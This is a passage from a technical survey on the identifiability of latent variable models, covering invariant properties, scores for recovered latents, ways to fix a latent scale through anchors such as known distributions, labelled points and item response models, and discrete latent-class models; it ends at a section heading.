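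The argument holds only if the disc's possible positions form an interval without gaps. If the disc appeared only between 1 and 2 cm and between 3 and 4 cm, a function defined on just those positions could swap the two ranges and still be smooth and invertible.

### What each class preserves

The table shows what survives under four classes of transformation. All four may reorder the coordinates, but only the last can blend them.

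| Property | Coordinate-wise, ψⱼ(*z*ⱼ) | Affine per coordinate, *a*ⱼ*z*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ | Scaling, *a*ⱼ*z*ⱼ | General linear, *Mz* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order along a coordinate | Up to reversal | Up to reversal | Up to reversal | No |
| Level sets (which observations share a value) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantile position | Up to reversal | Up to reversal | Up to reversal | No |
| Mutual information between coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
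| Conditional independence of coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative size of differences | No | Yes | Yes | Only for parallel differences between whole vectors |
| Ratios of values | No | No | Yes | Only for whole vectors on one line through zero |
| Zero | No | No | Yes | Only the zero vector |
| Distances and angles between vectors | No | No | No | No |

Quantile position is the share of observations with a smaller value. For image 2 it is one third in both Model A and Model B, because a third of all discs are less than 2 cm from the edge.

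Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the average of log[*p*(*x*, *y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]. Reparameterising *x* multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same derivative, which cancels, so mutual information stays the same. The spread of a single latent can change. Differential entropy, a common measure of spread, is 1.6 bits for the disc's position in centimetres and 5.6 bits for the cube of that position.

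Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that equivalent representations also agree on conditional independence, for a similar reason. If *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*, their joint density given *Z* is the product of a factor for *X* and a factor for *Y*. Changing coordinates multiplies each factor by the derivative for its own variable, so the density is still a product. Algorithms that infer a causal graph from conditional independences can therefore give the same graph for every equivalent set of coordinates.

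Angles between vectors can change even when equivalent representations differ only in the units of their coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 reduces the angle to 5.7 degrees. Rotations preserve both distances and angles, and scaling all coordinates by the same factor preserves angles. A later section covers the same problem for cosine similarity in language models.

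Anyone can check whether a property is invariant by applying the allowed transformations and seeing whether it changes. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, give each language model *i* a latent ability θᵢ, and each test question *j* a discrimination *a*ⱼ and an easiness *b*ⱼ. The chance of a correct answer is a fixed S-shaped function of *a*ⱼθᵢ + *b*ⱼ. According to their theorem, all solutions with the same probabilities rank the abilities, discriminations and easiness values in the same order.

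The claim is right about the abilities. Discriminations cannot be negative, so the ability scale cannot be reversed, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Given the assumed S-shaped function, even the relative sizes of ability differences are meaningful.

But the ranking of questions by easiness can change. Subtracting 1 from every ability and adding *a*ⱼ to every *b*ⱼ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If one question has discrimination 1 and easiness 0, and another has discrimination 3 and easiness −1, their easiness values become 1 and 2, which reverses their ranking. The ranking is therefore meaningful only after the analyst fixes the zero of the ability scale.

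### Averages, peaks and midpoints

Researchers often compare the average latent values of two groups. Suppose one group has the values 1 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3.5. The first group has the higher mean, 3 against 2.75. Taking the square root of every value keeps all the individuals in the same order, but the means become 1.62 and 1.64, so the second group now has the higher mean.

If one group is ahead of another at every quantile, its mean stays higher under any increasing transformation of the scale, and reversing the scale reverses the order. For example, the values 2 and 6 keep a higher mean than 1 and 5 under any increasing function, because 2 is greater than 1 and 6 is greater than 5. Comparing medians instead of means helps only when the medians are actual observations. With an even number of observations, the usual median averages the two middle values, so an increasing function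 can change which group's median is higher. Stevens objected to linear interpolation of percentiles on ordinal scales for the same reason.

Two peaks in a histogram of latent values need not indicate two types of case, because the height of a density depends on how much the coordinate stretches or compresses each region. For example, let *z* be standard normal, with a single peak of height 0.40 at zero. The function tanh, a common component of neural networks, maps the line to the interval from −1 to 1 and compresses large positive and negative values near the ends. The density of tanh(*z*) still has a height of 0.40 at zero, but this is now the lowest point between two peaks of height 0.77, at about −0.96 and 0.96. The number of peaks is therefore not meaningful for a coordinate identified only up to smooth invertible functions. A sudden jump in the density does survive these functions,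 as the section on discrete and quantised latent variables explains.

Interpolation has the same weakness. Halfway between images 1 and 3, Model A's position coordinate is 2, so its decoder draws the disc at 2 cm. Model B's coordinate is 14, the average of 1 and 27, so its decoder draws the disc at 2.41 cm. Both images look like plausible intermediate steps, so a smooth sequence of interpolated images is no evidence that the latent scale is right.

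### The strength of a causal link

Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that a recovered causal model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, because the scale of each latent is arbitrary. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the model can still determine how strongly one latent influences another.

To measure the influence of *V*ᵢ on *V*ⱼ, they imagine cutting the causal link and feeding *V*ⱼ's mechanism an independent copy of *V*ᵢ, drawn from *V*ᵢ's overall distribution. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution of the latents and the distribution after the cut, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. All the other mechanisms cancel, leaving the average over the original distribution of

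log [ *p*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ | *v*_pa(j)) / ∫ *p*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ | *v*_pa(j)) *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ) d*v*ᵢ ].

Reparameterising *V*ⱼ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same derivative, which cancels. Reparameterising the causes only changes the variable of integration. The influence is therefore the same in every equivalent model. If *V*ᵢ is the only direct cause, the denominator is the overall density of *V*ⱼ, and the influence equals the mutual information between *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ.

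For example, let *V*₁ be standard normal and let *V*₂ equal 2*V*₁ plus independent standard normal noise. The influence of *V*₁ on *V*₂ is ½ log₂(1 + 2²), or 1.16 bits. A second model that stores exp(*V*₂) instead of *V*₂ gives the same value. But if an experimenter sets *V*₁ to 1, the average of *V*₂ is 2, while the average of exp(*V*₂) is 12.2. The natural logarithm of 12.2 is 2.5, so the two models' averages differ even on the same scale.

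Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect changes in causal mechanisms between experiments. If the weight in the example fell from 2 to 0.5, the influence would fall to 0.16 bits in both models. But the influence also depends on how much the cause varies. Halving the standard deviation of *V*₁ reduces the influence from 1.16 bits to 0.5 without any change in how *V*₂ responds to *V*₁. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether raising the cause raises or lowers the effect.

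### When a weak class is enough

Xi and Bloem-Reddy extend the idea from statements to tasks. They define a task as selecting points in the latent space, often by encoding observations, and then computing an output from them, such as a new image or a test result. The task is identifiable if all equivalent models give the same output for the same observations.

The table compares four tasks in Models A, B and C. Model C is a linear blend with coordinates (*p* + *b*, *p* − *b*), and its "position coordinate" is the first one. Each entry gives the position in centimetres and the brightness of the disc that the model draws.

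| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the position coordinate of image 1 to 2 | 2, 0.8 | 1.26, 0.8 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Add 1 to the position coordinate of image 2 | 3, 0.4 | 2.08, 0.4 | 2.5, 0.9 |
| Average the latent vectors of images 1 and 3 | 2, 0.7 | 2.41, 0.7 | 2, 0.7 |
| Copy the position coordinate of image 3 into image 1 | 3, 0.8 | 3, 0.8 | 1.9, 1.7 |

The first task fails because the number 2 has no fixed meaning. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that this affects causal models when an intervention sets a latent to a chosen value. Copying a value from another image avoids the problem because the copied number changes along with the coordinate. This illustrates their sufficient condition, which is that the selected points transform in the same way as the latent space and the second step gives the same output for the transformed model and points as for the originals.

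Adding a fixed amount to one coordinate is a popular way to demonstrate disentanglement. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that equivalent models produce the same images for every shift and every observation only if the models differ by at most a translation. Even changing the units from centimetres to millimetres can make the images differ. But the demonstration can still support a weaker claim. In Models A and B, the shift moves the disc without changing its brightness, and this would remain true under any coordinate-wise reparameterisation.

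Whether a class is good enough depends on the task. Averaging works under any linear ambiguity but not under a coordinate-wise one. Copying works under a coordinate-wise ambiguity if we match the coordinates, but in Model C it produces a disc brighter than white.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy's main example of a task that can be done despite coordinate-wise ambiguity is testing which of two observed variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, causes the other. The analyst fits a model with two independent latents and checks whether *X*₁ is independent of the second, *z*₂, as it should be if *X*₁ is the cause. Reparameterising *z*₂ does not change whether it is independent of *X*₁. With limited data, though, a test that uses the values themselves can give different results on different scales, unless it first converts them to ranks.

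### Scores for recovered latents

Researchers usually check an identifiability theorem by simulating data with known latents and scoring how well they are recovered. Each score is unchanged by certain transformations of the learned latents, and these may not be the ones the theorem allows. Joshi and colleagues examine this problem for two scores. The mean correlation coefficient matches each learned coordinate to a true latent, and *R*² is the share of the true latents' variance that a regression on the learned coordinates explains.

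The mean correlation coefficient has two common versions. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, so it suits latents identified up to order and scale. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it also tolerates separate nonlinear distortions. A linear regression tolerates any linear blend. With two independent standard normal latents and unlimited data, three simple encoders would score as follows:

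| Encoder | Pearson matching | Spearman matching | Linear *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled: (10*z*₁, −3*z*₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distorted but separate: (exp 2*z*₁, exp 2*z*₂) | 0.27 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Blended by a 45-degree rotation | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 |

Pearson matching ranks the blend far above the encoder that separates the latents perfectly. Under a theorem that guarantees recovery up to coordinate-wise reparameterisation, the encoder that separates them should rank higher.

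Spearman matching fixes this problem but shares other weaknesses with Pearson matching. Both score only the matched pairs, so an encoder that keeps one latent and drops the rest can get a perfect score of 1. Both also pick the best match among many candidates, so chance correlations can raise the score. Joshi and colleagues found in one simulation that random numbers with half as many coordinates as there were samples got a Pearson score of 0.83. They recommend always reporting a random encoder's score for comparison. None of the scores they tested met all of their requirements, yet 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed relied on the mean correlation coefficient.

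*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) shows how the choice of score should follow from the theory. The paper seeks a causal abstraction, which is a small causal model that summarises a larger system, such as a few factors that capture how many neurons affect one another. It proves that any one-to-one substitution of a factor's values leaves the behaviour of the observed variables unchanged, with or without interventions. The substitution need not be continuous, so the order of the values has no meaning and each factor is only a nominal scale. If each factor is a linear function of the variables that determine it, and each also has an observed variable that it alone influences, only the factor's unit and zero remain arbitrary.

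Saulus and colleagues conclude that scores designed for linear ambiguity make sense only if we assume linear mechanisms. In their simulations with at least some linear mechanisms, the average Pearson score was 0.83. With only nonlinear mechanisms, it fell to 0.63. In the nonlinear case, a score that also detects nonlinear dependence was 0.79 with 64 observed variables and 0.70 with 16. The theory predicts some of the gap between the two scores, but a score that searches over nonlinear relationships tends to be higher anyway.

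They also tested whether each recovered factor matched a true one, by rotating one of the two sets at random and scoring again. In six settings with partly linear mechanisms, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 before rotation and from 0.58 to 0.70 after. In the weakest setting, rotating the true factors lowered the score only from 0.73 to 0.68, a drop smaller than the variation between simulated systems.

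## How latent values can be given a fixed scale

Either a convention or an anchor can fix a latent variable to a single set of values. A convention, such as setting the variance to 1, picks one member of the equivalence class without adding information about the variable. An anchor is outside information that rules out the other members, such as the measured position of the disc in a few images. Different kinds of anchor can be false in different ways, but a convention can't be false because it makes no claim about the world.

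Suppose two laboratories recover the disc's position up to a scale and a constant, and both set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1. The disc's distance from the edge is uniformly distributed between 1 and 4 cm in the first laboratory's images and between 1 and 2 cm in the second's. A disc 2 cm from the edge then has the value −0.58 in the first laboratory and 1.73 in the second. One unit is 0.87 cm in the first and 0.29 cm in the second. Each laboratory can reproduce its own values exactly, but the values are not comparable between laboratories.

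A statement such as "the variance is 1" is a convention if the analyst chose the unit to make it true, but an anchor if someone measured the variance in a known unit.

### A known distribution

Suppose the coordinates are already separate, and we know from the program's code that the position is uniform between 1 and 4 cm. Take two models in which position has this distribution, and let *h* be the continuous invertible map from one model's position coordinate to the other's. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of images with a position below *t*.

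If *h* is increasing, an image has a value below *h*(*t*) in the second model exactly when it has a value below *t* in the first. Both coordinates have the same distribution, so *F*(*h*(*t*)) = *F*(*t*). Since *F* rises steadily over the range, *h*(*t*) = *t*. If *h* is decreasing, the same reasoning gives *F*(*h*(*t*)) = 1 − *F*(*t*), so

*h*(*t*) = *F*⁻¹(1 − *F*(*t*)).

Only the identity and this one reversal remain. For the disc the reversal is 5 − *t*, so an image at 2 cm has the value 2 or 3. Knowing which of two discs is further to the right determines which value is correct.

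Even when a latent variable has an asymmetric distribution, the order of its values can be reversed without changing that distribution. For an exponential variable with mean 1, the map t ↦ −ln(1 − e⁻ᵗ) does this, swapping 0.1 and about 2.35. Asymmetry rules out the reversal only if we already know that the remaining ambiguity is affine, because no order-reversing affine map preserves an exponential distribution.

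Known distributions do not fix the order of the coordinates either. An alternative model can swap them by converting each disc's brightness rank into a position value between 1 and 4, and its position rank into a brightness value between 0.2 and 1.

The model can still fit the images if the assumed distribution is wrong. Suppose the program makes *p*² uniform between 1 and 16, so that more discs appear towards the right, but the analyst assumes that position is uniform. The model then assigns the value 1.6 to a disc at 2 cm and 2.6 to a disc at 3 cm. These values are only the discs' ranks, converted to the distribution the analyst assumed, and the analyst could not detect the error from any number of images.

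Knowing the latent distribution is not enough to separate the coordinates, because maps such as the radius-dependent rotation can mix them without changing the distribution. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider it very difficult in general to construct a distribution that only the identity map leaves unchanged.

### Freezing the priors of several environments

Data from several environments can help fix the latent values. In the auxiliary-variable model of Khemakhem and colleagues, training learns both the mixing function and the latent distribution in each environment. Xi and Bloem-Reddy instead freeze the latent distributions, either from the start or after some initial training. With enough environments, the latent values are then unique, including the order of the latent variables and the direction of each, even if the mixing function can be any injective function.

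In one example, two uncorrelated latents have variance 1, and their means are fixed at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in three environments. An undetectable transformation *A* must preserve all three distributions. As in the earlier proofs, the distortion cancels from the ratio of two densities, so the ratio is the same at *z* and *A*(*z*). The logarithm of the ratio between the second environment and the first is *z*₁ − ½, so *A* cannot change *z*₁. Between the third environment and the first, it is *z*₂ − ½, so *A* cannot change *z*₂ either.

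The general theorem uses an exponential family with *K* sufficient statistics *T*(*z*), weighted by a parameter vector η that differs between environments. The same cancellation gives

(ηᵢ − η₀) · (*T*(*z*) − *T*(*A*(*z*))) = 0

for each environment *i* besides a reference environment. If there are *K* linearly independent differences ηᵢ − η₀, then *T*(*A*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*). If *T* also takes a different value at every point, *A* is the identity.

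The published theorem requires only that the *K* + 1 parameter vectors span the space, which is not quite enough. The proof requires the differences between the vectors to span the space. For example, the means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) span the plane, but they lie on one line. Reflecting the latents across that line, which sends (*z*₁, *z*₂) to (1 − *z*₂, 1 − *z*₁), preserves all three distributions.

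Fixing the means also rules out alternative models that rotate normal latents and their means together, which was the exception to the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues. The reason is easiest to see in the linear case. If *x* = α + *Fz* + noise, the average observation in an environment with latent mean μ is α + *F*μ. Subtracting one environment's average from another's gives *F* times a known vector, and with two latents, two such differences determine *F*.

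Whether frozen priors are an anchor depends on where they came from. If an analyst learns the priors in training and then freezes them, they are a convention, because another group could freeze different priors and get different values that are equally unique. Xi and Bloem-Reddy recommend publishing the frozen parameters so that others can reproduce the results, but they leave open how to choose the distributions.

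An analyst can use the data to reject some false priors. If the frozen means are one standard deviation apart but the real means are two apart, no invertible mixing function can correct the mismatch, so the model fits badly. But if the real latents are the cubes of variables that follow the frozen distributions, the model fits perfectly and returns the cube roots of the real latents. The analyst can therefore test assumptions about how the environments differ from one another, but not the choice of scale used to describe them.

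### Triangular generators

Xi and Bloem-Reddy also obtain unique values from a single environment, by restricting the mixing function. They require as many observed variables as latents, in a triangular arrangement:

*x*₁ = *f*₁(*z*₁), *x*₂ = *f*₂(*z*₁, *z*₂), *x*₃ = *f*₃(*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃), and so on.

Each function must increase with its last argument. The latent distribution must be fixed in advance and have a positive density everywhere, but the latents may be dependent.

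Suppose two such models fit the data. The map from one model's latents to the other's is also triangular and increasing, and it preserves the fixed distribution. Its first coordinate is an increasing function of *z*₁ alone, so it must equal *z*₁ by the argument about known distributions. For each value of *z*₁, the second coordinate is an increasing function of *z*₂ that preserves the distribution of *z*₂ given *z*₁, so it must equal *z*₂. The same argument applies to each remaining latent. If the latent distributions are unknown but the latents are independent, the triangular form still ensures that each latent in one model is an increasing function of the corresponding latent in the other, but that function is unknown.

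The assumption about the world is that one measurement depends on a single latent, a second depends on that latent and one more, and so on in a known order. A thermometer and a pressure gauge on a sealed tank approximately fit this assumption, because the thermometer responds only to temperature and the gauge responds to both temperature and the amount of gas.

In the example of two voices and two microphones, the triangular assumption is false because both microphones record both voices. A triangular model still fits the recordings perfectly, because a triangular increasing map exists between any two distributions with positive densities. A perfect fit therefore doesn't support the assumption. The fitted model is Darmois's construction again, so its first latent is the first recording on a new scale, with both voices still in it. If the microphones were listed in the other order, the first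 latent would be the second recording on a new scale.

If two sets of measurements share the same latents, a triangular model that uniquely determines the latent values from one set also determines them for the other. For clinical measurements and genetic data with shared latents, Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest fitting the few clinical variables with a triangular model and the genetic data with a more flexible one.

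### Decoders that preserve distance

The observations can supply a scale if equal steps in the latent space produce equally large changes in the data. Model B of the disc violates this condition. Raising its position coordinate from 1 to 2 moves the disc by 0.26 cm, but raising it from 63 to 64 moves the disc by only 0.02 cm.

Preserving volumes is a weaker requirement than preserving distances, but once the coordinates are separated, it is enough to rule out nonlinear rescaling of each one. Zheng and colleagues prove that only a linear map of each coordinate remains if the mixing function preserves volumes and the sources are independent normal variables. For separated coordinates, either volume preservation or normality would be enough by itself, provided the learned model meets the same conditions. Volume preservation makes the product of the slopes *h*₁′(*z*₁)*h*₂′(*z*₂) constant in size,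 and since *z*₁ and *z*₂ vary separately, each slope must be constant. Normality is enough because a monotonic map from one normal variable to another is affine. Volume preservation still allows the coordinates to be rescaled in ways that offset each other, for instance by doubling one and halving the other.

Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues uses distances, and it separates the coordinates as well. It makes these assumptions:

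- The true latents are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The true generator is smooth and injective, and it changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + δ in either direction.
- The learned decoder satisfies a similar bound, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly.
- The latent values fill a bounded convex region.

Going from the true latents to an image and then to the learned latents changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + δ)². A map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which on a convex region can only rotate, reflect or shift the points. Independent component analysis (ICA) then removes the rotation, so the learned latents match the true ones up to order, sign and an error that vanishes as δ goes to zero. The unit is still a convention, since the theorem sets each variance to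 1, but equal steps along a learned coordinate now correspond to equal steps of the true latent.

The error bound is large unless δ is tiny. Before ICA, it is *c*√(2δ + δ²) times the diameter of the latent region, where *c* is about 18.8 for three latents. If distances change by up to 1 per cent, the bound is 2.7 diameters, which is too large to be informative. To reduce it to a tenth of the diameter, the distortion must be below about 0.0014 per cent. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. For realistic generators, then, the theorem explains why the method could work but does not guarantee that it will.

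### A moving square

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a white square that slides across a black frame. A small shift to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white at the square's right edge and an equally thin strip black at its left edge. The strips have the same area wherever the square is, so shifts of the same size change the image by the same amount. If a decoder preserves distances along this path of images, equal shifts of the square must therefore correspond to equal changes in the latent value.

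The published calculation is heuristic because it uses a derivative that does not exist for sharp-edged images, where the distance between two images grows with the square root of the shift. Blurring the images slightly solves this problem, as the paper's appendix explains. The distance must also be added up in small steps along the path, because two squares that do not overlap differ by the same number of pixels however far apart they are.

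If the size of the square varies too, the scale is no longer uniform. A square four times as wide has edges four times as long, so the same small movement changes the image by twice the distance. The generator distorts distances by a factor that depends on the ratio of the largest square to the smallest, and this factor is unbounded if squares can be arbitrarily small.

This approach also fails for the disc, because moving a white disc by a millimetre changes the image five times as much as moving a disc of brightness 0.2 by the same amount. For a large disc with soft edges, an encoder that preserves these distances arranges the images like a fan, with brightness as the distance from the pivot and position as the angle. Each of the encoder's two coordinates then mixes position and brightness nonlinearly, so ICA cannot separate them. The distances also depend on the camera. If the sensor were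 twice as sensitive on the right side of the frame, a centimetre there would be twice as long in the latent space.

Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, then applied ICA to the latents. They tuned only weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to limit how much a decoder stretches distances. Their main score, modularity, measures how far each coordinate carries only one factor. ICA raised the average modularity across the datasets from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three methods designed for disentanglement. On photographs of a real robot, however, one of those methods scored 0.51, while the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44.

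These are best-case figures, because the models were selected using the true factors. Modularity also ignores the scale of a coordinate, so the scores are evidence that the method separates factors, but not that it spaces their values evenly. Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that the distance assumption is hard to test. One can measure how much a trained decoder stretches distances, but doing the same for the true generator would require the true latents.

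### Labelled points

If a coordinate is identified up to an affine map, two labelled observations fix its scale. Suppose a coordinate is 7 for a disc known to be at 1 cm and 13 for a disc known to be at 4 cm. The position in centimetres is then 0.5 times the coordinate, minus 2.5, so a value of 9 means 2 cm. The labels also determine whether position increases or decreases with the coordinate. If only the unit and sign are unknown, one labelled observation with a non-zero coordinate is enough.

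If the coordinate may have any monotonic distortion, labels fix only the labelled points and bound the values between them. The table shows what an analyst could conclude about image 2 from Model B, which assigns it a position coordinate of 8. The true position is 2 cm.

| Positions of the labelled discs | Assumed distortion | Position of image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 cm | Affine | 1.33 cm |
| 1 and 4 cm | Monotonic | Between 1 and 4 cm |
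| 1, 3 and 4 cm | Monotonic | Between 1 and 3 cm |
| 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 cm | Monotonic | Between 1.5 and 2.5 cm |

The affine assumption gives the most precise answer, but it is the only assumption that gives a wrong one. A third label can expose the error. For example, the disc at 3 cm has the value 27, which the affine scale would convert to 2.24 cm. Two labels can't expose the error because a line can be drawn through any two points. With a monotonic scale, a value beyond the outermost labels is known only to lie further out.

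Errors in the labels carry over to every value read from the scale, and their effect is larger when the labelled points are close together. If two discs are 1 mm apart and one label is off by half a millimetre, the unit is wrong by half. Using labels also requires each coordinate to represent a single property. If a coordinate blends position with brightness, two discs at the same position can have different values, and no scale for position can fit both.

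### Interventions with known values

Setting a real quantity to known values can give its latent coordinate a fixed scale. Without such an anchor, setting the model's latent to a number has no fixed meaning. If a technician sets the real disc's brightness to 0.5, every resulting image has the same value on a separated brightness coordinate, and that value now stands for a brightness of 0.5. Each setting labels one point, and a slow sweep through all settings would calibrate the whole coordinate.

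Sometimes researchers know only the size of a change. Suppose a motor moves each disc exactly 1 cm to the right at a time. Model B's coordinate then goes from 1 to 8 to 27 to 64, and the analyst learns that each of these steps corresponds to the same distance. The scale within each step is still undetermined. For example, a coordinate equal to *p* + 0.1 sin(2π*p*) also rises by exactly 1 whenever the disc moves 1 cm, but it rises unevenly in between. Shifts of many different sizes determine the scale within the steps too, leaving only the zero point unknown.

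This anchor fails if the known number measures something other than the latent. A technician may know the voltage across a lamp but not how much light it gives off, and a doctor may know the dose of a drug but not its concentration in a cell. The coordinate would then represent voltage or dose, which may be a nonlinear function of the quantity of interest.

### Many yes-or-no answers

Psychologists rarely have labelled abilities, but they often have many test questions. An item response model, such as the one that Qu and colleagues applied to language models, assumes that a person with latent ability *z* answers question *j* correctly with probability

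*P*(*Xⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *f*(βⱼ + αⱼ*z*),

independently of their other answers once *z* is known. Here βⱼ and αⱼ are again the question's easiness and its discrimination (how strongly success depends on ability). The analyst specifies the response function *f*, usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With several abilities, *z* and αⱼ are vectors.

In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) ask whether the answers determine the question parameters when the distribution of abilities is unknown. They first remove the linear ambiguities by convention. They set the abilities' means to 0, their variances to 1 and their correlations to 0, and they compare models with a measure that ignores rotations.

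Exact identification still fails for almost every choice of parameters. The exceptions include parameters for which a question does not depend on ability. Otherwise, any small enough change to the parameters can be offset by a change in the distribution of abilities, so that the distribution of answers stays exactly the same.

A finite test puts only finitely many constraints on the distribution of abilities. Ten questions have 1,024 possible answer patterns, so even unlimited data supply only 1,023 independent probabilities, while the distribution can vary in infinitely many ways. Cui and Xu give an example in which abilities are normally distributed and one question is made slightly easier. They restore the probability of every answer pattern by changing the density of abilities between −1 and 1, with a correction small enough to keep the density positive. The new distribution can also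 match the original's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments, so knowing those would not distinguish the two.

The ambiguity is small when the test is long. For *n* questions, Cui and Xu prove that the parameters of any two equivalent models differ by at most

*C* exp[−*c*(log *n*)²],

where *C* and *c* are positive constants. This shrinks faster than any power of *n*. Squaring the number of questions raises the exponential factor to its fourth power, so a factor of 0.1 becomes 0.0001. The theorem gives no values for the constants and applies only above some unspecified length, so it does not say how much ambiguity a test of 40 questions has.

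In their proof, Cui and Xu set a few questions aside and use the rest to estimate each person's ability, with an error of about 1/√*n*. Among people with the same answers to the rest, the success rate on a question set aside is close to *f*(βⱼ + αⱼ*z*), so applying the inverse of *f* gives an approximate value of βⱼ + αⱼ*z*. These people still differ somewhat in ability, which causes an error that Cui and Xu reduce with a series of corrections. Longer tests allow more corrections, which explains the unusually fast rate.

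The distribution of abilities is less certain than the question parameters. The bound on its ambiguity, measured by how much people's abilities would have to change on average to turn one distribution into another, shrinks only as 1/√*n*. The number of abilities must also be known in advance, because a change in the distribution of the other abilities can look like an additional ability that weakly influences the answers.

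### What the response function contributes

All of this depends on the specified response function. With the logistic function, one unit of ability always adds αⱼ to the log-odds of success on question j, so equal steps of ability have a definite meaning. If each question could have its own unknown increasing curve, any increasing transformation of ability would fit equally well, however many questions there were.

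Sometimes two specified functions fit equally well too. Suppose all discriminations equal 1, and a second analyst replaces the ability *z* with *w* = e*ᶻ* and the logistic function with *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is *w* times e raised to the power βⱼ. The success probabilities are identical for every question:

| Person | Ability *z* | Ability *w* | Success if βⱼ = 0 | Success if βⱼ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
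| First | 0 | 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 73% |

On the first scale, the second person is exactly halfway between the other two, but on the second scale that person is much closer to the first person. No set of answers can show which analyst is right, because the analysts differ only in what they mean by a unit of ability.

The logistic function meets the theorem's conditions on *f*, but the cumulative normal distribution, another classic choice, does not, because the ratio of its curvature to its slope grows without limit.

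If the response function is wrong, adding questions makes the estimates more precise, but the scale stays distorted. In a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 per cent right by guessing. For a question with easiness 0 and discrimination 1, the logistic model converts a success rate of 25 per cent to an ability of −1.1. It therefore gives nearly the same value to everyone who mostly guesses, even if their real abilities differ widely.

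## Discrete and quantised latent variables

A latent variable with only a few possible states has no continuous scale that could be stretched. Equivalent models may number the states differently, but they group the observations in the same way. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, argue that this makes discrete latent variables easier to interpret than continuous ones, whose numerical values have no stable meaning. Their argument holds if the hidden quantity is discrete and the measurements are varied enough to reveal its states.

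### Counting the relabellings

A *K*-state variable has *K*! possible labellings. A set of *d* separate binary variables has *d*! × 2*ᵈ*, because the variables can be listed in *d*! orders and 0 and 1 can be swapped in each variable. A single continuous coordinate has infinitely many reparameterisations.

| Latent variables | Relabellings that keep the variables separate | All permutations of the joint states |
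|---|---|---|
| One variable with three states | 6 | 6 |
| Two binary variables | 8 | 24 |
| Four binary variables | 384 | About 21 trillion |
| One continuous coordinate | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |

For several binary variables, almost all permutations of the joint states mix the variables. A theorem that identifies each variable separately therefore has to rule out almost all of these permutations.

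When discrete variables are recovered up to their order and the labels of their values, a few labelled observations can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose four binary variables are recovered without error, and we know that three observations have the true states 0000, 0011 and 0101. The first variable stays constant across these observations, the second changes only in the last, the third changes only in the middle one, and the fourth changes in both. Each learned variable shows one of these patterns, possibly with 0 and 1 exchanged, so we can tell which variable it is and which of its values means 0. The three labels leave only one of the 384 possible ways to match the learned variables and their values to the true ones. If a variable were continuous and recovered up to an unknown monotonic distortion, any finite number of labels would leave the distortion between the labelled points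 undetermined.

A discrete variable may not preserve the order of the values it represents. If the program draws the disc only at 1, 2 and 4 cm, a model can number these positions 2, 1 and 3, and its mixing function can still draw every image correctly. The numbers are then only a nominal scale, whereas a continuous coordinate would have kept the order, up to reversal.

### Three imperfect tests

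In a latent-class model, every case belongs to one of *r* hidden classes, and the observed variables are independent within each class. Suppose a clinic gives each patient three imperfect tests for an infection:

| Class | Share of patients | Positive on test 1 | Positive on test 2 | Positive on test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 20% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Not infected | 80% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

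An analyst who sees only the test results, and never learns who is infected, can reconstruct all the numbers in this table. Let *w* be the share of one class, and let *dⱼ* be the difference between the two classes' positive rates on test *j*. The tests are independent within each class, so they are correlated only because the classes differ. The covariance of tests *i* and *j* is

*c*ᵢⱼ = *w*(1 − *w*)*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ,

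and the average product of all three tests' deviations from their means is

*t* = *w*(1 − *w*)(1 − 2*w*)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃.

Squaring *t* and dividing by the three covariances removes the differences:

*t*²/(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃) = (1 − 2*w*)²/[*w*(1 − *w*)].

The clinic's data give 2.25 for the left side, so *w* is 0.2 or 0.8, which are the same solution with the classes swapped. The covariances then determine the differences, and the overall positive rates determine the remaining parameters.

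Two tests would not be enough, because the model would have five unknown parameters and only three independent probabilities to determine them. For example, if the two classes are equally large, positive rates of 80 and 20 per cent on both tests produce the same distribution of results as rates of 90 and 10 per cent on one test and 72.5 and 27.5 per cent on the other.

Even with three tests, the results don't show which class is infected or whether the classes differ by infection at all. An earlier illness that triggers all three tests could produce the same results.

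### Kruskal's condition

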